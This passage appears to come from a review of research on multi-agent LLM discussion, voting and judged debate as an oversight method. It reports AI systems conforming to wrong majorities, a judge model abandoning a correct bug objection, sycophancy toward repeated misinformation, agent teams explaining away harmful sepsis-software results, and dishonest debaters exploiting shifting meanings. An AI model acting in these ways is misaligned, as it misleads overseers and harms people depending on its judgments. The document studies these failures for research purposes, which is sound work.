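Wu and colleagues also tracked models that initially agreed with the majority. When the majority was right, these models ended up right more than 97% of the time. When it was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but in one of its teams, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. These corrections were rare, yet they were the factor most strongly associated with a correct final answer, particularly on the larger puzzles. With other factors held constant, the final share of correct roles was also about 8.5 points higher when the first proposals produced no clear majority.

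To find out whether good reasons caused the improvement, Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 rate how sound the models' reasons were. Models that followed highly rated reasons ended up right more than 90% of the time, while most of those that didn't were right less than 55% of the time. The test is partly circular, however, because DeepSeek-R1 had the correct solution and was told to give the top rating only to reasons that correctly identified an error or led to the right decision. High ratings would have coincided with right answers even if the reasons had no influence.

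### Comparisons with an equal budget

A fairer test gives the vote as much computation as the discussion. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) ran this test on 23 open-weight models of up to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of a model each answered three times in the discussion, while the same model answered nine times independently for the vote.

| Test | One answer | Discussion | Vote over nine answers |
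|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic subjects | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Everyday reasoning | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Discussion and voting both beat a single answer on the last three tests. The only difference between the two methods that chance would not easily explain was voting's lead on everyday reasoning. The copies wrote about the same amount of text under both methods, but discussion used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the copies had to reread one another's responses.

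That rereading also caused an error that could easily be mistaken for a failure of discussion. Every model has a limit on how much text it can process at once. In long discussions, the transcript sometimes reached this limit and left no room for a reply, and the scoring program marked the empty reply as wrong. In one such case, Qwen3.5-27B scored 24% on a science test with a limit of about 16,000 tokens and 82% with a limit of about 131,000. When Ferreira and colleagues fixed this problem, discussion's deficit in one comparison shrank from 1.8 points to almost nothing. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) argues that even when the transcript fits, reading peers' responses uses up tokens that a model could have used for its own reasoning.

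Zhao and colleagues got a result more favourable to discussion. Four copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% after three rounds of discussion, compared with 71.6% for a vote over 20 answers. With OLMo-3-7B, discussion averaged 60.1% and the vote 58.2%. But small sets of questions had a large influence on these averages. About 2.5 points of discussion's 3.2-point lead with Qwen came from a set of 60 questions on morality, where discussion got 30 right and the vote 18.

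Zhao and colleagues used a judging step after the last vote in some of their panels, so they also checked whether a better way of choosing the final answer could explain the gains. The judging step raised average accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5% when applied to the first answers. With the same step, accuracy was 78.3% after two rounds of discussion and 78.5% after three. The extra gain of about two points came from the rounds, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reading the others' answers from that of having more attempts.

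Discussion may do better on tasks where the evidence is easy to overlook. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o had to infer product attributes that a listing didn't state. Discussion beat a vote when both used ten calls to the model, particularly when the clues were harder to find. However, the calls in a discussion are longer, so discussion used more tokens.

When budgets are equal, discussion and voting usually perform similarly, and which one does better depends on the model and the test. This evidence comes from small or older models. Ferreira and colleagues chose small ones because the strongest models already answer nearly all such questions correctly, so discussion could improve little.

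### Mixing model families

Discussion might work better between models that make different mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues found that when the first majority was wrong, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical copies.

Discussion did slightly worse than a vote by the same models. Across 80 teams of three different models, discussion averaged 88.4%, while a vote over nine answers from the same three models averaged 89.4%. The gap was almost the same on a second set of questions. The most attractive feature of mixed teams is that several weak models can together beat the best of them, and voting was enough to produce this benefit. In the 19 cases where discussion raised a team at least ten points above its best member, the average gain was 13.5 points with discussion and 16.4 with a vote by the same models.

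A mixed team can also do worse than a team made up only of copies of its best model. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), most mixed teams of small models scored somewhere between the worst and the best single-model teams. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that the mixed team scored lower than the best single-model team in six of eight comparisons. On one mathematics test, a Qwen team scored 58.8%, but a team that was half Qwen and half Llama scored only 33.7%. A striking exception on the same test was a team of Llama and Ministral, which scored 62.0%, although Llama scored 39.3% and Ministral 20.7% in teams of their own. If a later study confirmed this result on other questions and in comparison with an equal-budget vote, it would be good evidence that two models can make up for each other's weaknesses.

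Whether models come from different companies is therefore a poor guide to which ones to combine in a panel. Zhao and colleagues instead selected models that answered different questions correctly. They made many slightly altered versions of one model by adding random noise to its parameters, then chose four so that at least one of them answered correctly on as many questions as possible. Over five runs, this raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points compared with a discussion between unaltered copies of the model. The gain shows that it helps if at least one model in the panel has the right answer, although the models still have to identify that answer as correct during the discussion.

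Discussion has a clearer advantage on creative tasks, but also a clearer drawback. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compared discussion with voting in teams of five model families. Discussion raised the quality score from 79.2 to 85.6 on one test and from 78.8 to 84.1 on another, but it made the results less varied on both. The loss of variety may be acceptable to someone who wants one good idea.

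### When only a minority is right

Like a vote, discussion often loses a correct answer that only a minority holds. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that as groups grew from three to seven agents, the share of cases in which a wrong majority overrode a correct minority rose from 11.4% to 17.7%. The share in which the correct minority prevailed fell from 7.9% to 2.5%.

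He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, measured how often a majority vote overrules a correct minority. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 discussed 1,754 questions for two rounds. They ended up split two to one on 686 of them, and the minority was right in 175 of these splits. The majority vote scored 74.3%, and siding with the minority only when it was right would have raised accuracy to 84.3%. Always siding with the minority would have lowered accuracy sharply, because the minority was wrong in about three quarters of the splits.

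Minority Sentinel is a program that decides when to override the vote. It uses decision trees trained on 22 features of the discussion, such as how often participants endorsed each side and whether the minority kept its position or introduced new arguments. GPT-4o supplies eight of the features by assessing the quality of the reasoning. The program overrode the vote 48 times, 39 correctly and 9 wrongly, for a net gain of 30 correct answers, or 1.7 percentage points.

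The true gain is probably smaller, because He et al. chose the threshold for overriding separately for each test, using the same predictions on which they measured the gain. The best single threshold for all the tests gave a gain of 1.1 points. Setting a threshold also requires questions with known answers, which a developer may not have.

When He and colleagues had GPT-4o read the discussions and pick a side, it made 70 correct overrides and 94 wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. They attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the participants. Minority Sentinel did better mostly by using data on how the participants behaved. Its three most-used features were counts of endorsements, and it still raised accuracy by 1.4 points without GPT-4o's assessments. It is therefore useful for finding suspicious majorities, but it depends only slightly on whether the minority's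 reasons are good.

Other methods are meant to give the minority more influence during the discussion. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses an extra model to select the responses that disagree most with one another and with the majority, and passes only those on to the next round. A participant in a majority of two might then see only the dissenting answer, instead of another copy of its own. With four small models, this method beat a plain vote by 1.1 to 5.9 points on average. Ordinary discussion beat the vote with two of the models and lost to it with the other two.

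*The Consensus Trap* (2026) has participants take turns writing a single solution, so that a minority can correct a mistake before the others build on it. This helped substantially when the researchers deliberately corrupted the majority. When they corrupted only a minority, average performance was about the same as with a vote.

AgentAuditor, from *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), is the method that relies most directly on reasons. It finds the points where the participants' reasoning diverges and compares the evidence for each side at those points. In the library case, this would mean checking the accounts for e-book licences instead of comparing two complete budgets. On school mathematics problems where only a minority was right, AgentAuditor chose the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 7% for a model judging the answers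 in the usual way. Where the majority was right, it kept the right answer 97% of the time. At these rates, it would be more accurate than a majority vote if the minority was right in more than about 4% of the cases where one side had the correct answer.

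## Why models change their answers in a discussion

When a model in a panel discussion switches to another model's answer, the transcript rarely shows why. It may have switched because of the other model's reasons or because most of the panel gave that answer. It might also have changed its answer even if there had been no discussion.

### Separating the possible causes

Researchers separate these causes by repeating the second round from the same first answers and showing the participants something different each time. Suppose 100 copies of a model have each answered that the town spends $3.9 million on its libraries, because they left out the e-book licences. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

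| What each copy sees before it answers again | Copies that switch to $4.2 million |
|---|---|
| Only its own first answer | 20 |
| Its own answer and peers' answers of $4.2 million | 35 |
| The same answers with the peers' reasons | 45 |

The no-peer control in the top row shows that 20 copies would have switched without any discussion. Seeing the peers' answers accounts for another 15 switches, and seeing their reasons for another 10. Without the control, a researcher might attribute all 45 switches to the discussion.

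In another run, each copy of the model sees answers that a program picked at random. If the copies adopt these as often as their peers' real answers, they are reacting merely to seeing another answer.

These comparisons don't isolate every influence. A copy that sees only the answer, $4.2 million, may recheck its list and find the missing licences by itself, but this would be counted in the table as an effect of the answer alone. Adding reasons also makes the prompt longer, and length alone can affect a model, so some experiments include a run with filler text in place of the argument.

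### Many answers change without any peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, made most of these comparisons with five copies of the 2024 model GPT-4o. The copies first answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and disagreed on 1,048. The researchers had complete data for 1,040 of these, which gave them 5,200 pairs of a copy and a question. Each copy then answered these questions again in three separate runs. It reconsidered alone in one run, saw the other four copies' answers in another, and saw those answers with the reasoning behind them in the third.

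The copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 47% when they saw their peers' answers, and 51% when they also saw their peers' reasoning. Reconsidering alone therefore produced almost three quarters as many changes as the full discussion. Of the 3,277 answers that copies kept when they reconsidered alone, 29% changed to a peer's answer when the copy saw only the peers' answers. Another 15% changed to a peer's answer only when the copy also saw the reasoning.

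The 37% is high partly because Hao and colleagues used only questions on which identical copies of the model had already disagreed, so the model was probably unsure of the answers. The wording of the prompt also matters. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The rate varies widely between models. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, without peers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

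Much newer models also vary when they work alone. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which each model reviewed the same conference papers ten times. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten reviews for only 56.5% of the papers. Ten matching scores is a strict requirement, but a panel of such models would change some of its scores in any second round, even without a discussion.

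### Right and wrong answers both spread

Hao and colleagues also checked whether following a peer helped. Of the 960 answers that copies kept when alone but changed to a peer's answer in discussion, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. The net gain was only 54 right answers. But about half of the copies that started with a wrong answer and kept it when alone had no peer with the right answer, so following a peer could not have corrected them.

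A fairer comparison includes only wrong copies that had at least one correct peer, and adjusts for how many peers supported each copy's first answer. The 24.4% figure below follows from the difference Hao and colleagues report.

| What the copies saw | Wrong copies that adopted the right answer | Right copies that adopted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Peers' answers only | 33.1% | 24.4% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 40.4% | 32.1% |

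When a copy had a correct peer, helpful changes were eight or nine percentage points more common than harmful ones. More copies switched to a right answer than to a wrong answer with similar support, so they were doing more than counting answers. This is probably because GPT-4o sometimes recognises the right option once a peer has pointed to it, even if it didn't choose that option itself.

The peers' reasoning raised helpful changes by about seven points and harmful changes by about eight, so it didn't widen this gap. In this experiment, seeing reasons made the copies more likely to switch but didn't improve their choice of when to do so.

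The number of correct peers mattered much more. In another test, Hao and colleagues used the answer key to control how many of a copy's four peers were right. The copies' accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. One correct peer among three wrong ones made little difference, which is consistent with the earlier finding that groups tend to drop correct minority answers during discussion.

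Sharing reasoning made no net difference to the accuracy of the group's majority vote. The vote was right on 76.22% of all 4,900 questions before the second round and on 77.35% afterward, whether the copies had reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, the full discussion corrected 107 group answers, made 107 others wrong, and used 57% more tokens. Individual copies did benefit from reading the reasoning, averaging 45.9% accuracy on the disputed questions, compared with 42.2% after reconsidering alone. However, a copy that joins a majority that was already right improves its own score without improving the group's.

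These results come from one round of discussion between copies of an old model. They don't show whether models would make better use of reasons over several rounds, or if each model knew different things.

### Plausible wrong reasons

Hao and colleagues tested how the presentation of an answer affects a model by having a single peer give the same wrong answer in four ways. They built 500 cases from questions on which the reasoning of other copies had apparently misled GPT-4o, and assigned the model the right answer at the start. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

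| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and general text that doesn't solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer more often when it came with irrelevant text than when it came with only a claim that it was correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the opposite, which would make sense if it detected that the text was irrelevant. All three models were most likely to adopt the wrong answer when it came with incorrect reasoning that addressed the question.

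The content of an argument can therefore influence a model, which is part of what reasoned disagreement requires. But in no run did a peer give good reasons for a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether good reasons are more persuasive than bad ones. Length may also explain some of the longer texts' effect. Because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o was easy to mislead, the rates would probably be lower in an ordinary discussion.

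### Conformity and sycophancy

"Conformity", a term borrowed from psychology, means adopting a group's answer because the group holds it. "Sycophancy" is a model's tendency to agree with its user. In both cases, the model responds to who holds a view, or how many do, rather than to the evidence for it.

Repeating a claim can have a similar effect, even though repetition adds no evidence. *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, from University of Arizona News, describes tests of seven older models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, in long conversations that contained repeated false statements. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the misinformation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics, presumably because they had less knowledge to check the claim against. Some alternated between accepting and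 rejecting the same false statement within one conversation.

Four of the same seven models, including GPT-4o, also corrected all their errors when they got a second chance to answer. Making a model less likely to change its answers might therefore prevent some good changes along with the bad ones.

Hao and colleagues found signs of this trade-off when they tried to reduce conformity. They trained a program to predict which copies would adopt a peer's answer, then gave the most susceptible fifth a prompt that encouraged independence. Among those copies, harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1 points, though the drop in helpful changes was close to what chance could produce. Accuracy did not detectably improve. The program was fairly good at predicting which copies would switch, but much worse at predicting which switches would do harm. To encourage only copies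 with correct answers to keep them, a developer would need some independent evidence about which answers are correct.

### Seven judges agree after one round

In a panel of different models, disagreement can disappear almost at once. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven companies judge whether 600 short programs were correct. The judges included GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Kimi-K2.6. The correct verdict came from running each program's full set of tests. The judges first worked separately. In each of three later rounds, every judge saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and gave a new verdict.

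Shu could follow 291 programs through every round. The judges were unanimous on 39.5% of them at first, 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three. The accuracy of the majority verdict rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%, a gain of two correct verdicts.

To find out what caused the agreement, Shu repeated the first discussion round under other conditions and compared the results on 280 programs. The last two percentages below follow from Shu's other figures.

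| What the judges saw | Programs with a unanimous verdict |
|---|---|
| First verdicts, given separately | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with standard phrases as reasons | 78.2% |
| No peers, only a request for a careful second look | 83.6% |
| The peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
| The peers' real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

A second look alone reproduced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity, and showing the verdicts without reasons reproduced 91.5%. Including reasons added 4.3 percentage points to the result with verdicts alone. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the longer prompt might explain it.

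Judges that never saw one another's verdicts could still converge if many of their first disagreements were careless mistakes on easy programs. Judging the programs again would correct these mistakes, and the dissenters would then agree with a majority that was already right. In that case, the individual judges became more accurate even though the panel's verdicts hardly changed.

Reasons also had less chance to influence the judges in Shu's design than they would in a longer discussion. The judges saw only short excerpts and had to put their verdict on the first line of the response, so they couldn't write out a reply to an objection before deciding whether to accept it.

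When judges changed their verdicts after seeing their peers' real ones, 96.3% of the changes were towards the majority, compared with 89.5% when the verdicts shown were random. Shu takes this to show that displayed verdicts steer the judges, but the test with random verdicts is weaker than it looks because each one had an 82% chance of being "correct". At that rate, excluding ties, the majority of six random verdicts would be "correct" about 99% of the time. Judges that had only become more lenient on a second look would therefore appear to follow the majority. A better test would have shown random majorities for each verdict equally often.

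Among the seven judges, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after seeing real peers' verdicts and reasons, while Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. Ranking the judges by how often they changed their verdicts gave almost the same order when the peers' verdicts were random and their reasons were standard phrases. How often a judge changed its verdict evidently depended more on the judge than on the arguments it read.

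### Dissent as a warning sign

In the first round on all 600 programs, a four-to-three split among the judges was a useful sign of error. The majority was right on 65.3% of the programs with that split, compared with 85.5% of the others.

Discussion removed this warning sign. Among the 291 programs that Shu followed throughout, the majority was wrong on 24 at first, and 16 of those had at least one dissenting judge. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and the judges were unanimous on all of them. If a developer had sent every split vote to a person for checking, that person would have seen two thirds of the errors before the discussion and none after it. However, the person would have had to check 176 programs to find those 16 errors.

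In one case, a judge correctly found a bug but then dropped its objection without addressing the bug. Its explanation was that "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

As fewer judges dissent, it also becomes harder for outside evidence to change the verdict. Shu ran a fifth of each program's tests and replaced one judge's vote with the outcome. With seven judges, replacing one vote can change the majority only if the split is four to three. Before the discussion, 10 of the 291 programs had such a split, and replacing each judge in turn corrected the verdict on two of them. Only two programs still had such a split after one round of discussion, and none did after the next. The replacement vote changed no verdicts after the first round.

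The benefit was small even before the discussion, but a developer who wants to use disagreement as a warning should record the votes before the models read one another's answers, or even review their own. Saving these first votes takes almost no effort and keeps the information available after the discussion.

### Unreadable responses

Shu started with 600 programs but could follow fewer than half to the end, because Shu dropped a program as soon as any judge's response contained no verdict that the software could read. After the first round of discussion, 323 remained.

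The missing programs were unusually contentious. Before the discussion, the judges had split four to three on 31.1% of the programs that Shu later dropped in that round, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. Comparing all 600 programs before the discussion with the 323 afterwards would show unanimity rising from 25.0% to 93.8%, but part of that increase would come from losing the contentious programs.

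Shu avoided this mistake by comparing the same programs before and after. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, also contributed to 256 of the 277 losses in the first round. When Shu left it out, unanimity among the other six judges still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. Dissent therefore did collapse, but Shu measured this mainly on programs that were easier to judge. The effect of discussion on the most disputed programs, where good arguments might matter most, remains largely unknown.

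### Models that argue but keep their answers

The models in Hao and Shu's study seem quick to change their answers when others disagree. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) found what looks like the opposite with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.8-27B. Panels of two or three models discussed 50 political and social survey questions that have no right answer. Each model chose an option and wrote a paragraph explaining its position. It then replied to the others, and after each reply it reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering and its current view of the question.

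Qian varied the tone of the instructions. The friendly version told models to seek common ground, and the hostile version told them to test positions and agree only for a substantive reason. Depending on the panel, models reported strong agreement with the other model's message in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, but in only 10% to 19% under hostile ones. A separate model that read the replies without seeing these reports mostly reached the same assessment. Yet 92% to 97% of the models' final choices matched their initial ones.

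In one exchange, GPT-5.6 Terra and another model, Inkling, both completely disagreed with the statement that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Even so, they exchanged specific objections and answered them. Terra challenged two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both objections and rewrote its position, but still completely disagreed with the statement.

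Instructing a model to disagree changed answers only slightly more often than ordinary discussion did. When Qian secretly instructed one model to oppose the other's central conclusion, the share of recipients that replied with mild disagreement rose from 26% to 76%, but only 7.7% changed their choice, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary discussions. The opposing argument did weaken Qwen's support for the text of its earlier position, which it rated 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.8 after neutral filler.

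Most of the apparent conflict with Hao and Shu comes from what they counted. Hao and colleagues repeated only the questions the copies disagreed on. If the answers to all other questions count as unchanged, the full discussion changed about 11% of the copies' answers. In Shu's first round of discussion, the judges changed 12% of their verdicts. In all three studies, roughly nine out of ten answers stayed the same. Unanimity can still rise steeply when few answers change, because one dissenter among seven is enough to prevent it.

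The remaining difference may come from the questions, the models or the prompts. Qian's models had no correct answer to discover, and they reported their choices alongside a reply instead of answering a direct request to reconsider. They also saw their earlier answers. Qian found a 46% probability that Qwen would repeat its earlier choice when the prompt contained only the question, and a 93% probability when the prompt also included Qwen's own answer. A model may therefore keep an answer partly because it has already given it. Neither a stable answer nor a changed one is good evidence of how the model judged the arguments.

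Models sometimes changed their answers after an objection. Qian examined cases in which a model strongly agreed with a message that had mildly disagreed with it. The model switched its choice in all of these cases in panels of GPT-5.6 models, and in 55% of them in panels of models from different families. Each type of panel had only 16 to 20 such cases. In one case, the other model had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the first model had overlooked.

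Qian suspects such discoveries are rare because all the models start from the same prompt and similar knowledge. Qian recommends giving them different information or tools. In the library example, one copy could have the accounts and another the suppliers' invoices, so each could supply facts the other lacked. The idea is plausible, but Qian didn't test it.

### Objections that nobody raises

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) used reviews of scientific papers to measure what a whole panel of models misses. They had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences, and compared the results with the human reviews and decisions. The models went through the usual stages: independent review, the submitters' rebuttal, discussion and a final decision.

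One model's scores agreed with human reviewers' about as well as another person's did. But the eight models' combined scores were only as good as those of 2.4 to 3.0 people, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers'. The eight reviews combined also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compared human and AI reviews for another machine-learning conference and likewise found too much agreement among the AI reviewers.

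Discussion didn't correct the shared errors. As the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but not closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026). Wei and colleagues also had nine models make the final decision on each paper. All nine went against the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. None of six remedies, which included using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity, both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

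The human reviews are a debatable standard, since reviewers and conferences make mistakes too. The count of missed weaknesses also leaves out valid problems that only the models found. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, rated AI reviews above those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could devise. A single AI review can therefore be excellent, but Wei and colleagues found that the eighth review adds little to the first, and that the discussion adds little to either.

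### Objections that nobody acts on

Even when a model notices a problem, the team may not fix it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine. In one task, a manager and eight programmers built software to decide which hospital patients needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No solution could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

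The teams favoured patient safety less than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases when a team was used instead of a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but small with two other models.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried having the programmers review one another's work, giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, and having the manager review everything. None of these worked reliably, even when reviewers were instructed to test the safety of the whole system and request changes. A group chat helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

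The main cause seems to have been that no agent took responsibility for the whole system. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, and those that saw harmful results more often ignored them, explained them away or treated them as another agent's job. The most reliable remedy was to combine a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change any part of the software.

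These teams were building something together rather than debating a question with a right answer, so the results don't measure how well critique finds factual errors. They do show that a procedure for raising objections may accomplish little unless some participant has the authority and duty to act on them.

### Where the five conditions fail

Reasoned disagreement starts with conflicting positions, which many discussions lack. In tests by Hao and colleagues, copies of GPT-4o gave the same answer to 79% of the questions. Qian's results suggest that when a developer makes models sound more hostile, they argue but still hold the same views. Giving the models different evidence is more likely to create a real conflict.

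Specific objections are easier to obtain. Qian's models raised them when instructed to, and the AI reviewers found many real weaknesses. This approach fails when every model overlooks the same problem, as happened with a third to almost half of the weaknesses that human reviewers identified.

Models often don't reply to objections because the procedure doesn't require them to. In the experiments of Hao and Shu, a participant could read an argument and give a new answer without responding to it. The judge that dropped its objection to the faulty program responded to the number of opposing votes and neither defended nor withdrew its claim about the bug. When Qian asked for a direct reply to each message, the exchanges were much closer to an argument.

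The newer models stuck to their concessions more consistently than the older ones. A GPT-5.6 model that fully accepted an objection to its choice usually changed the choice as well. The older models that alternated between accepting and rejecting a false statement went back on their concessions within a single conversation. Qian's discussions had only four or five replies each, so they don't show whether concessions would last through a long one.

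The most serious failure is that the outcome depends too little on the quality of the reasons. Reasons do have some influence, as the experiment with plausible wrong arguments showed. But among copies of GPT-4o, they increased harmful changes as much as helpful ones, and the vote was only as accurate as after reconsideration alone. Among Shu's judges, they increased unanimity a little and accuracy almost not at all. In both experiments, the first answers and reconsideration largely determined the result, so the discussion worked mostly as a consistency filter.

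## The argument for judged debate, premise by premise

In most panel discussions, a participant can ignore an objection and the majority decides the outcome. In judged debate, an opponent has a reason to press its objection, and a judge decides whether the objection is good. Irving and colleagues argued in 2018 that this arrangement favours the truth. Written out as premises, their argument is:

1. One debater wins only if the other loses, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.
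2. Any argument for a false answer contains at least one false step.
3. An able opponent can find that step.
4. The judge can check a single step, even if the whole argument is too long or too difficult.
5. False answers therefore lose to able opponents, and the best way to win is to answer truthfully.

Irving and colleagues summarize this as the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting.

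Neither debater is forced to lie, because both choose their own answers and may choose the same one. The rules are also stricter than in a school debate or a courtroom. A debater loses if one flaw is exposed, however good its other points were, or if it switches to a new argument. In one example, a debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and its opponent recommends Bali. The first debater can reply that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the opponent can answer that an express service takes two weeks. But if the first debater instead replies "Wait, no... Hawaii!", it should lose, because Bali was a good enough counterargument to Alaska.

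### From a large claim to a small one

A long argument is shaped like a tree, with the main claim at the top and the claims that support it below, each with its own support. A debate follows only one path down the tree.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. In a small version, a defender claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The defender must split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent chooses which to challenge.

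| Range in dispute | Defender's count | Defender's counts for the halves | Half the opponent challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge only has to check four sums and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. The defender could have put the extra prime somewhere else but couldn't have removed it. Doubling the range adds one round, so 20 rounds are enough for a range of about a million numbers.

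### What a limited judge can decide

To find out how far this method could go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. This means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube.

Working alone, such a program can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If a model supplies an answer with evidence, the program can also decide questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a large Sudoku. If an opponent then replies, the program can decide questions such as whether a player has a move that no reply can beat. Each further turn lets it decide questions that involve one more move or reply.

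If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the judge can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is which side would win a board game of limited length if both played perfectly. Working this out directly could require examining an enormous number of possible games. Two perfect players can settle it by playing one game, and the judge only needs to know the rules and see who won.

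The judge may not have to read much of the debate either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation with about a million elementary logical steps. The defender writes down the result of every step, and the opponent names a step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads 20 bits for the number of that step and three more for its result and inputs.

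Both results assume debaters that have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move. Irving and colleagues therefore offer PSPACE as an analogy, not as a prediction about real models.

### Cross-examination

Debaters can narrow a debate to a single claim only if the claims keep their meaning as the debate proceeds. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) reports that meanings often shifted when people debated physics problems. In one problem, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together or only the ice. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part under attack, though neither made the whole argument work.

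Their remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent may question a copy of the debater as it was when it made the claim. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the opponent later attacked, so it can't adapt its answer to that attack. With a language model, software can create the copy by removing the later messages from the prompt.

Suppose a defender claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four. It says that three of them are no greater than 5 and two are "between 5 and 10". If the opponent challenges the second count, the defender can say it meant 5 and 7. If the opponent then objects that this counts 5 twice, the defender can say that "between" excludes 5.

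With cross-examination, the opponent first asks an earlier copy of the defender whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says yes, the two counts overlap and don't add up to five different primes. If it says no, only 7 is left and the count of two is false. The opponent can also put the question to several copies and show the judge any contradiction in their answers. This binds the defender to its earlier statements, much as Hamblin's commitment stores do.

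The idea resembles an interactive proof, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful "prover" that it doesn't trust. The verifier can do more if it questions several provers that can't communicate, as detectives do with suspects in separate rooms. A suspect who doesn't know what the others have said has trouble keeping an invented story consistent. In cross-examination, the copies act as the separate provers. Barnes and colleagues showed that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

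A verifier can decide everything in PSPACE by questioning a single prover, with no opponent. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) argues that single-prover methods require an exact mathematical definition of a correct answer. Nobody has such a definition of human judgment, which a procedure can consult only by asking people questions. The general theorems about single provers then fail, but competing provers can still check each other.

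### Does every false answer contain a false step?

A debater can mislead the judge with claims that are all true. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) deals with this by adding to every argument the claim that its other claims support the answer. The opponent can then challenge that claim like any other.

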